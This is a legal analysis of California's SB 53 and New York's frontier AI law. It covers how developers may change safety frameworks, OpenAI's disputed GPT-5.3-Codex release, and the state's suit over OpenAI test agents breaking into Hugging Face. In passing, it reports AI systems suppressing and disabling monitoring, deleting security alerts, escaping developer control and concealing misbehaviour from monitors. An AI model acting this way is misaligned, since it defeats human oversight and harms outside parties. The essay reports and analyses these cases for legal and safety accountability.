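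The gap between practice and framework may have grown since. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes, including "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. If these requirements exist only in a blog post, OpenAI could probably drop them without publishing a justification, although the misstatement clause would still apply to its earlier claims about them.

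### A safeguard deleted five days before release

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model until an outside laboratory confirms that the model's filters block requests for help with biological weapons. The laboratory is running late and a competitor is about to launch a similar model, so the company deletes the promise.

| Day | What the company does | Which framework the public can read |
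|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approves a new framework without the laboratory test | The old one, which promises the test |
| 5 | Releases the model and its transparency report without the test | The old one |
| 30 | Publishes the new framework and a justification | The new one, 25 days after the release |

Both acts let the company delete the test, and neither separately requires outside testing before a release. The deletion is clearly material because the test was a condition for releasing the model. Publishing after day 30 would violate the act.

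Neither act specifies when a modification takes effect, so it is unclear whether the release on day 5 was legal. The company would argue that its framework changed on day 0, so the release complied with the only framework it had on day 5. Both acts give a developer 30 days to publish a modified framework after it "makes" a material modification, so a new framework can exist before the public sees it.

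The state would argue that the company must comply with the framework it has published. Each act uses a single sentence to require a company to write, implement, comply with and publish one document. If a private decision could change that document immediately, a company could escape almost any promise in it by approving a new version just before breaking the promise. On the state's view, the 30-day period would still be useful because a company could add a safeguard in an emergency and do the paperwork later. Adding a safeguard would not usually violate the published framework, although removing one could.

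The wording of the 30-day rule favors the company, but the purpose of the acts favors the state. A California court could side with the state just because California's act must be construed liberally. New York has no such instruction, so the company's chances would be better there. No court has ruled on the point in either state.

Even if its argument is accepted, the company has to prove that it changed the framework before the release. If it released the model on day 5 and approved the new framework on day 6, it broke the old one. Dated minutes would be much stronger evidence than an executive's later recollection that everyone had agreed to drop the test. The company must also have followed its own procedure for changes, since both acts require the framework to describe how the developer updates it. If the old framework required a board committee to approve changes and only the chief executive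 approved this one, the company probably broke the framework by deleting the test.

A framework could settle the timing by stating that changes take effect only when they are published. A developer that included this provision would give up the option of removing a safeguard privately, and neither act requires the provision.

The company must publish the transparency report by day 5, which makes the deletion harder to hide. A careful reader could compare the report with the old framework and notice that the laboratory's confirmation was missing.

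The misstatement clause limits how the company can explain this. Suppose it wrote on day 5, "We completed every step our framework requires." That might be true of the unpublished version, but the public would understand it as a claim about the framework on the company's website. The statement would therefore be misleading, and the company would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable because it knew readers had only the old version. It could avoid the problem by writing that it had removed the laboratory test on day 0, but that would disclose the change 25 days early.

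The company would be safer staying silent. It could list the steps it took without claiming the list was complete, and refuse to answer reporters' questions about the laboratory. But its website would still show the old framework, including the promise of a test the company had already decided to skip. The state could call that page a misleading statement about the management of catastrophic risk. The company would reply that both acts give it 30 days to replace the page. That argument is fairly strong for the page itself, but it would not cover a salesperson who sent the old framework to a customer on day 10 as proof of the company's precautions.

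During those 30 days, the company's own staff are the people most likely to know about the deletion, so the state would probably need a whistleblower to learn of it. Publication on day 30 would help the state investigate, but too late to affect the release. If the company had released the model's weights for anyone to download, it could not take them back.

If the laboratory finished its work on day 20 and the company then put the promise back, the better view is that the company would still have to publish and justify the deletion by day 30, because it made a material modification on day 0. The company might argue that its framework was the same as before and that it had nothing left to publish. But that reading would let a company suspend a safeguard for a single release without ever telling the public.

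New York could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. Its AI office could try to require developers to send it each revised framework on the day they adopt it. The public might still wait 30 days, but the state would know which version a developer had adopted before a release and not have to rely on the developer's records.

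## GPT-5.3-Codex and the duty to comply with one's own framework

A developer can change its framework, but it must follow the current version until it does. In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken this duty. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

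The accusation assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's statutory framework at the time. It probably was, because OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework fits the act imperfectly because OpenAI wrote it to prevent "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the act's thresholds. But that mismatch is a poor defense, because OpenAI had no other framework to point to.

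### The disputed wording

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" hacking capability if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of serious software vulnerabilities. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that it was the company's first model to reach this level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that it had High capability and treated it as High.

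A High rating for hacking calls for safeguards against misuse by malicious people and against misalignment, in which the model itself causes harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, says the rating "requires additional safeguards" and describes several: training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitoring for suspicious activity, and sending risky requests to a weaker model. These all address misuse. The dispute is about misalignment, and it depends on a few lines in two documents.

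| Where the wording appears | What it covers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, safeguards for High hacking capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" | "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Preparedness Framework, risks of High hacking capability | Models that could bypass OpenAI's own controls, such as monitoring | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
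| Preparedness Framework, entry on long-range autonomy | "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | High or Critical capability in any category that OpenAI tracks |
| System card, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards | High hacking capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without a human directing them.

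The first line of the table concerns use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to customers did not trigger it. If OpenAI broke it, the breach began when the company's own staff started using the model on a large scale, possibly before the launch. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) focuses on the model's release and describes the alleged breach as a failure to add safeguards before deployment. SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes internal use, but that doesn't help OpenAI because the duty to comply covers the whole framework, including its rules on internal use.

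### The two readings

OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant that misalignment safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High hacking capability with long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that autonomy.

The layout of the framework supports OpenAI's position. Each row of its table lists a capability, the risk it creates, and safeguards for that risk. The relevant risk is that a model gets around OpenAI's controls, and the row lists it only in conjunction with long-range autonomy. OpenAI could argue that a model that cannot act alone for long does not create this risk, so the safeguards have nothing to reduce. The safeguards column is also headed "guidelines", although most of its entries begin with "require".

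Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Two good arguments support his reading. The line on misalignment safeguards already contains a condition, large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI knew how to limit a safeguard and did not mention autonomy there. The framework also lists five kinds of argument that could show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and one of them is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI would therefore demonstrate a lack of autonomy as part of its case for the safeguards, and the lack of autonomy is not an obvious reason to skip that case.

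The framework's entry on long-range autonomy fits both readings. Taken literally, it calls for a misalignment report on any model with High capability in any tracked category. But the entry is a list of responses to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that a model must show some autonomy before the responses apply. The literal reading would also have required a misalignment report for every model OpenAI had treated as High in biology, starting with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

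The critics have the better reading, mainly because the framework treats a lack of autonomy as part of the case for safeguards. But the text is less clear than Calvin suggested, and a court that read each row as a whole could side with OpenAI.

If the critics are right about the meaning, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it complied. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months but reviewed their activity only afterward. It conceded in the system card that this could not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". It could still have relied on other arguments from its list, such as evidence that the model rarely tries to deceive people. The state would then ask to see the report in which OpenAI made that argument before using the model widely.

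Later events made the missing safeguards look more important. According to the state's complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is close to the risk the disputed line was supposed to address, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

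### Whether the model could act alone

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated it in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI used proxies because it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked this capability, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

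The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours. In one simulation, the model set off alarms, found a key to the security system in a log, and deleted the alerts.

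On the other hand, the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios that the security company Irregular used to test planning and recovery from errors. In some of Irregular's other tests, the model asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to. A model that stops to ask for help probably can't yet run an attack alone for days.

OpenAI used different standards of proof for the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. A company may reasonably be more cautious about one capability than another, but OpenAI was less cautious about the one it was less able to measure, and its assumption that the model lacked autonomy removed a safeguard.

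### What officials have done

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public finding, settlement or lawsuit about GPT-5.3-Codex. The state could have closed an investigation, continued one in private or never opened one, so the lack of public action doesn't show that it has accepted OpenAI's reading.

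California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes no separate claim that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. But one of the state's claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful, so a court could still consider the duty to comply indirectly. Until a court does, any account of what that duty means must be inferred from the text of the act and from comparisons with other laws.

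### "Implement" and "comply with"

The California Legislature included the words "comply with" in the section itself. The Legislative Counsel's digest, a summary printed at the top of SB 53, omits them and says that developers must "implement" their frameworks, but the digest is not part of the law.

Courts usually assume that each verb in a statute adds meaning. Implementing a framework most naturally means putting its people, tools and procedures in place, while complying with it means following it in each case. Suppose a company promises to monitor all its internal AI agents. If it builds the monitor and hires people to read the alerts, it has implemented the promise. If an engineer then turns the monitor off for a weekend to speed up an experiment, the company has failed to comply, even though the system is still in place.

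A company can also fail to implement its framework in a year without safety incidents, for example by never appointing the incident response team the framework describes. The penalty section mentions only a failure to comply, but the company would have a weak argument that the missing team carries no penalty, because it is not doing what its framework describes.

OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process". If true, this is good evidence that the company had implemented its framework, since it would mean that its committee met, reviewed the tests and reached a decision. But it does not show whether OpenAI complied with the framework. A committee could follow every step and still approve a model without a safeguard that the framework required.

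New York's amended act uses the same two verbs, so this analysis should apply there from January 2027, although the New York act lacks California's instruction to construe the law liberally.

### Small breaches and honest mistakes

SB 53 prohibits "materially" false statements and requires a justification for "material" changes to a framework, but the duty to comply has no such qualifier. The good-faith exemption applies only to the ban on false statements. On the plain text, a company that departs from its framework therefore breaks the law even if the departure is minor or an honest mistake.

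Another California law suggests that the omission matters. The state's Online Privacy Protection Act, which is in the same division of the Business and Professions Code, requires website operators to follow their own posted privacy policies. An operator violates it only by failing to comply "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially". Legislators therefore had a model for excusing trivial or blameless lapses, but they did not include those limits in SB 53.

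The act accounts for small breaches by tying the penalty to the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and is unlikely to do so over a report that was a day late. A court could also apply a maxim in California's Civil Code, "The law disregards trifles." But all three safeguards depend on someone's judgment after the breach, and none gives the company a right to depart from its framework.

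A good argument for this strictness is that the company writes the rule and can build leeway into it. If it expects to finish some tests late, it can promise them "within ten days of release" or let a named officer record an exception. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point about OpenAI. He called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because, he argued, the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary, and only prohibits violating the plan or lying about it.

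If a court decided that the framework required misalignment safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it did not would be no defense to the breach. That belief might reduce the penalty, and it would matter more if the state challenged OpenAI's public claims of compliance.

Disclosure would not be a defense either. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) correctly explains that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI and focuses on "transparency and risk management". The risk management part is important here. OpenAI was fairly open in the system card about the limits of its monitoring, but a company that skips a required safeguard fails to comply even if it discloses the omission.

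### Whether descriptions bind

Much of a framework describes what the company does rather than promising what it will do. The act encourages this style by requiring a framework that "describes" how the developer approaches ten subjects. If only sentences containing "will" or "must" were binding, a company could cover all ten subjects in the present tense and be bound on none of them. A court would probably avoid a reading that left the duty to comply with so little effect.

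That argument has limits, because a framework may also contain background and predictions that no one can comply with or violate, such as OpenAI's remark that it is "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". A description most plausibly binds a company when it sets out a procedure for managing catastrophic risk, because the act defines a framework as a set of documented protocols for managing that risk.

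In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the act at least three times that year, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. By then OpenAI's statutory document was the Frontier Governance Framework, which names hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its four categories of risk. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published risk tiers in these categories for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rejected the claim, saying it published its results in its system cards and frameworks. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control.

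The framework supports only part of the accusation. OpenAI wrote that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", set out no tiers for harmful manipulation, and did not expressly promise to publish a model's tier. The accusation is stronger on loss of control, because OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of that risk, documents its assessment results in a report on each model, and publishes details in system cards or other reports.

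If these sentences bind OpenAI, it could show that it estimated the risk for each model and reported the result, perhaps under another heading. The framework treats self-improvement by AI as one source of loss of control, and OpenAI does assess self-improvement under the Preparedness Framework. But loss of control also includes models that deceive people or evade supervision, so that assessment would cover only part of it. Otherwise OpenAI would have to argue that a sentence about what it "currently" does describes only its practice in May 2026. The state could reply that OpenAI has to keep that description accurate if the document is also its legal framework.

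### Three sentences from the Preparedness Framework

Suppose the Preparedness Framework were still OpenAI's statutory framework. Three of its sentences would bind the company to very different degrees.

The first is a firm promise, although OpenAI wrote it in the present tense: "Prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations." These are automated tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a computer failure prevents OpenAI from running the self-improvement tests, but it releases the model anyway, then runs them three days later and finds nothing dangerous. OpenAI has still broken its framework, because the sentence requires all the tests before release. The short delay and harmless result affect only how serious the breach is.

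OpenAI's best defense would be that the model was not "covered". The framework applies to a deployment if it could plausibly reach a danger threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in ambiguous cases. A decision the group recorded before the release would strongly support this defense, while one it made only after a complaint would look like an excuse.

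The second sentence gives OpenAI discretion over outside testing. If the company deems that a deployment warrants deeper tests, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible." OpenAI could release a model without outside tests if it had honestly concluded that they were unnecessary. But if meeting minutes showed that OpenAI considered the tests necessary, that a qualified laboratory was free, and that an executive canceled the work to launch before a competitor, OpenAI would have met its own conditions and would be bound by its commitment that it "will work with third-parties."

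The outcome is less certain if nobody at OpenAI considers whether outside testing is necessary. OpenAI could argue that it never deemed such testing necessary, so the duty never arose. The state could answer that a protocol for making a decision requires the company to make one. In contract law, courts often require a party with discretion to use it honestly, and a California court might apply the same idea here.

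The third sentence is a statement of intent. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have any models at the Critical level, and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". According to Capital, OpenAI has since rated Astra as Critical for hacking, apparently without updating the framework first. Failing to meet that expectation would probably not be a violation in itself, because a sincere expectation can turn out to be wrong.

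Courts have been reluctant to hold companies to such language in other settings. In a 2017 case about Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, the federal appeals court that covers California held that investors could not sue over the code's statements because they were aspirational. The comparison is imperfect because that court was deciding whether statements had misled investors, while the question under SB 53 is whether a company did what its framework required. But the distinction between a goal and a rule would probably matter under both laws.

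A nearby rule in the framework could apply to the same conduct. If a model has Critical hacking capability, the framework firmly commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If OpenAI continued without specifying them, the state could rely on that commitment instead of the sentence about what OpenAI expected. The missing update would matter little if OpenAI had specified the safeguards somewhere else before continuing.

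### Who resolves an ambiguity

The Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but it does not give anyone at OpenAI similar authority over what the required safeguards mean. A court would therefore have to interpret the disputed line itself, and it could do so in at least three ways.

A court could borrow a rule from contract law to interpret OpenAI's framework. Under California's Civil Code, if a contract remains uncertain after other rules of interpretation have failed, courts should read it most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty. A framework is not a contract, but the reason for the rule also applies here, because OpenAI alone chose the words and the public had to rely on them.

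OpenAI could argue instead that a law imposing penalties must give fair warning, so a company should not be penalized for breaking a rule that reasonable people could read in two ways. That argument usually protects people from unclear rules that someone else wrote. It is less persuasive from OpenAI, which wrote the rule, can ask its own staff what they meant, and can correct the text at any time. OpenAI wrote this version in April 2025, before SB 53 was signed, but it had three months between the signing and the law's effective date to look for ambiguities.

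The court could also ask how a reasonable outside reader would understand the text. This is the most attractive approach, because the act requires publication so that outsiders can see how a company manages catastrophic risk. Under this approach, evidence of what OpenAI privately intended would matter less. If internal drafts from 2025 showed that its staff always meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy, the drafts would support the claim that OpenAI acted honestly, but readers of the published framework could not have known about them.

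Reading every ambiguity against the company would encourage lawyers to replace specific rules with phrases such as "appropriate safeguards", which are hard to violate. The Frontier Governance Framework already uses that sort of language. It describes a level of hacking capability very similar to High but has no rule about misalignment safeguards at that level, so the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could hardly arise under it.

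Courts should defer more readily when a company has openly reserved a judgment for itself. In July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" of the Preparedness Framework the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not directly answer Fortune's question about this. Like the later Frontier Governance Framework, the Preparedness Framework leaves decisions about thresholds to the company's "holistic judgment". Readers of that phrase know that OpenAI will weigh the evidence, so the state would need to show that the company ignored its process or reached a conclusion no reasonable person could defend. The line on misalignment safeguards reserves no such judgment.

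### Clarifying a framework after a breach

OpenAI published its explanation of the disputed wording on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The timing may be worse for OpenAI than The Midas Project argued, because the safeguards concerned internal use and its staff may have been using the model widely before the release.

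If the framework's text is ambiguous, a court may treat OpenAI's explanatory note as evidence of what the company meant, though that evidence is weaker once the company has a reason to prefer one meaning. If the text required the safeguards, the note could not change what OpenAI had to do before it issued the note.

In *McClung v. Employment Development Department* (2004), the California Supreme Court considered an amendment that the legislature had declared only restated what the law already meant. The court disagreed and refused to apply the new text to earlier conduct. A company should find it at least as hard to change its framework retroactively by calling the change a clarification.

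SB 53 also gives companies no grace period to correct a breach. The Online Privacy Protection Act, by contrast, gives a website operator 30 days after being notified to post a missing privacy policy. Under SB 53, a company that skips a promised safeguard in March has still violated the law even if it adds the safeguard in April, though a quick correction would be a good reason for a smaller penalty.

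The note probably did not amend the framework either. OpenAI wrote that it would make its meaning more explicit in "future versions", so the old wording stayed in place. If OpenAI had changed the text to make misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy, the change would have applied only to later conduct, and the company would have had to publish and justify it if it was material. But a company that says its wording was always clear enough has little reason to call the correction material.

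OpenAI could have taken a safer course with little effort by writing the misalignment report before its staff used the model widely. In the report, it could have argued that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while acknowledging that its tests were only proxies. The framework allows that kind of argument and calls for the limitations of the evidence to be included. The state could still have disputed whether the argument was good enough, but OpenAI would have had a dated document showing that it had complied with its own rule under either reading.

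## The Hugging Face attack and the ban on false safety statements

If a company tells the public that it is following its framework when it isn't, SB 53 treats the false statement as a separate violation from breaking the framework. New York's act copies this rule. No court appears to have applied it yet. The closest case is California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face, in which the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, but the suit's two stated claims rest on older laws.

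### What developers may not say

The misstatement clause has two parts. The first applies to every frontier developer and covers statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Suppose a laboratory with $40 million in revenue trains a frontier model and tells a customer that outside biologists found the model no more useful than a search engine for making a pathogen. If the biologists actually found it more useful, the laboratory has broken the law, even though it is too small to need a framework.

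The second part applies only to large developers and covers statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. A company that wrote "we ran every test our framework requires" after skipping one would violate it. That statement would usually violate the first part too, since the tests are part of how the company manages catastrophic risk. The second part extends the ban most for claims about procedure, such as a claim that a board committee reviewed the framework in May when the committee never met.

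The California Legislature did not limit the clause to published documents or public statements, so it can apply to a sales presentation, an interview, or a letter to the attorney general. But the statement has to be about catastrophic risk or the framework. A company that overstated the accuracy of its chatbot's tax advice would not violate the clause, though it might violate consumer law.

A statement must also be "materially" false or misleading, and the act does not define the word. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks with false "Made in U.S.A." labels, the California Supreme Court treated a misrepresentation as material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. If a company said its filters blocked 99% of restricted biology requests, the error would probably not matter to a reasonable person if the true figure was 98.7%, but it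 would if the true figure was 60%.

An accurate number can still mislead. If a company's filters blocked 99% of plainly worded requests but only 60% of disguised ones, publishing only the first figure would make the filters seem much stronger than they are.

Vague claims are harder to challenge than specific ones. "We take safety seriously" is close to an opinion. To prove that "we use appropriate safeguards" was false, the state would need evidence that the company itself thought its safeguards were inadequate, or that no reasonable developer could have called them appropriate. "A person watches every test" is a much riskier claim, because one unwatched test makes it false.

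### Honest mistakes

The clause exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that wrongly announced that its test environment had no connection to the internet, for example, would have to meet both conditions.

| What happened before the announcement | Good faith | Reasonable | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers inspected the environment that week and missed a fault that a careful inspection could not have found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
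| An executive relied on an inspection from before the company rebuilt the environment | Yes | No | No |
| A spokesperson had a clean inspection report but privately believed it was wrong | No | Arguably | No |

The act does not specify whose good faith counts. A spokesperson may sincerely repeat a claim that the company's engineers know is false. California's Civil Code generally treats a company as having notice of what its agents know and ought to pass on to it, so the company would have trouble relying on the spokesperson's ignorance. It would probably also have to prove that the good-faith exemption applies, since courts usually place that burden on the party claiming an exemption.

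Whether an assurance was reasonable depends on what the company could have known at the time. An attack in July doesn't make an assurance from May unreasonable, but it might be unreasonable to repeat that assurance in August without checking it.

### What California alleges

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has tested the allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

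The allegations closest to the misstatement clause concern OpenAI's public assurances. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told the public it conducted experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight, and that it used robust monitoring and secure test environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed the safeguards of its public models during experiments, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

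The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The complaint's introduction does not identify those policies.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The Vanguard USA quotes Bonta's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", but the figure in the complaint's introduction refers to losses of control, and an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone.

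The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI responded to the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will keep doing so.

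This dispute matters to the rest of the case because the state needs internal records to show what OpenAI knew when it gave its assurances. SB 53 would be of little help in getting them, because it contains no general duty to hand over test logs and a refusal to answer is not a false statement. But a false answer to a subpoena could violate the misstatement clause if it concerned catastrophic risk.

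Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state is challenging. KPBS describes the money as damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties.

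OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that since the attack the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations, and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. That makes OpenAI's complaint understandable, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading.

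The state mainly accuses OpenAI of not being candid enough before the attack, though it drew partly on what OpenAI disclosed afterward. OpenAI would have a fair grievance if the state penalized it merely for those disclosures, and relying on them even in part could make other companies more cautious about publishing what went wrong.

### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies act against a public nuisance. The introduction does not mention SB 53, and neither CBS News nor the Associated Press reports a claim under it. It is unclear whether the body of the complaint alleges a violation of SB 53. The caption does not rule this out, because the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over practices that another statute makes unlawful.

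The state had good reasons to rely on the older laws. Under the Unfair Competition Law's ban on fraudulent practices, California courts ask whether the public was likely to be deceived. The state does not have to connect the deception to a catastrophic risk, and the company's good faith is not a defense. A nuisance claim does not require a false statement. SB 53 preserves the state's rights under existing law, so Bonta did not have to choose between SB 53 and the older laws.

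### Tests and internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to cover the risks of "internal use" in their frameworks and in their confidential summaries to the state. The act does not specify whether a test counts as internal use.

OpenAI could argue that testing is part of developing a model. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment", which suggests that development and use are different activities. On this view, a model that writes the company's software is in internal use, but a model that its engineers are still evaluating is not.

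The state could answer that an activity can be both testing and internal use. An engineer who gives a model a task and lets it act on company computers is using it in the ordinary sense, whatever the purpose of the task. The legislature also excluded evaluation from the definition of "deploy", so it could have made the same exception for internal use but did not. The state's reading is the better one, especially since California courts must construe the act liberally, but they are not certain to adopt it.

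The misstatement clause avoids this problem. It covers catastrophic risk from a frontier model, and the definition of that risk expressly includes risk from development. A false claim by OpenAI about how it contained dangerous models during tests could therefore violate the clause even if a court decided that testing did not count as use.

Another difficulty is that a model still in training may not count as a frontier model, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and tests the unfinished model on hacking tasks after 6 × 10^25. The company is already a frontier developer, but it could argue that the model is not yet a frontier model. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) identifies the models in the Hugging Face attack as GPT-5.6 Sol and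 an internal prototype. OpenAI might be able to make this argument about the prototype, depending on how much computing it had used by July, but the argument would be weak for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model had passed the threshold.

### Whether there was a catastrophic risk

The attack appears to have been the kind of incident the law covers. According to the state, the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, either of which would be enough to qualify.

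The difficulty is scale, because none of the reports of the suit describes a death, a serious injury, or damage to Hugging Face close to $1 billion. The act does count intangible property, so stolen data could add to the total.

But a risk can be catastrophic even if no catastrophe occurs. The state would have to show a foreseeable and material risk that OpenAI's testing would contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident. KPBS reports that the lawsuit raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. If the agents could have disabled a group of hospitals as easily as they entered Hugging Face, more than 50 people might have died or been seriously injured.

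OpenAI has described its models as going to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI could argue that agents with such a narrow goal had no reason to attack a hospital. The state could reply that the agents had no obvious reason to attack another company either, but did so because it helped them with their test.

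Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", but SB 53 would require more than that. A developer might foresee that an agent could break into another company's server without foreseeing a material chance of mass casualties. The state would have a stronger case if OpenAI's own assessments had found that the tested models could attack critical infrastructure. The complaint also mentions that OpenAI has long warned about AI-powered cyberattacks, which makes it harder for the company to claim surprise.

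The act does not specify how likely a harm must be before the risk is material. A 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths would surely qualify, while a 1 in 10 million chance probably would not. Without evidence about what these models could do to more dangerous targets, a catastrophic risk is plausible but unproven.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

SB 53 requires developers to report an event to the state only if it is a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face attack does not fit well into any of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

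| Kind of incident | How it applies to the attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or changes to or theft of, model weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No reported harm near the thresholds |
| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | Alleged loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

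The act defines catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, so the natural reading is that the risk materializes only when harm on that scale occurs. The state could still try to argue that the second kind covers any harm from an attack that might have been catastrophic.

The state's best argument is that the models deceived OpenAI. The state would have to show that they used "deceptive techniques" against the company, not just that they got past its controls. A person who climbs over a fence, for example, defeats a security measure without deceiving anyone. The complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, alleges generally that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", but the state would need to connect that allegation to this attack.

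The act excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI might claim the exclusion because its agents were taking a test. That claim seems weak if the test was designed to measure hacking ability, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls.

Even then, the deception must have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. To prove this, the state would rely on the same evidence about possible attacks on more dangerous targets.

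If the attack qualified, OpenAI had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and a public announcement would not have replaced that report. The company announced the incident on 21 July, so the deadline would have been no later than 5 August.

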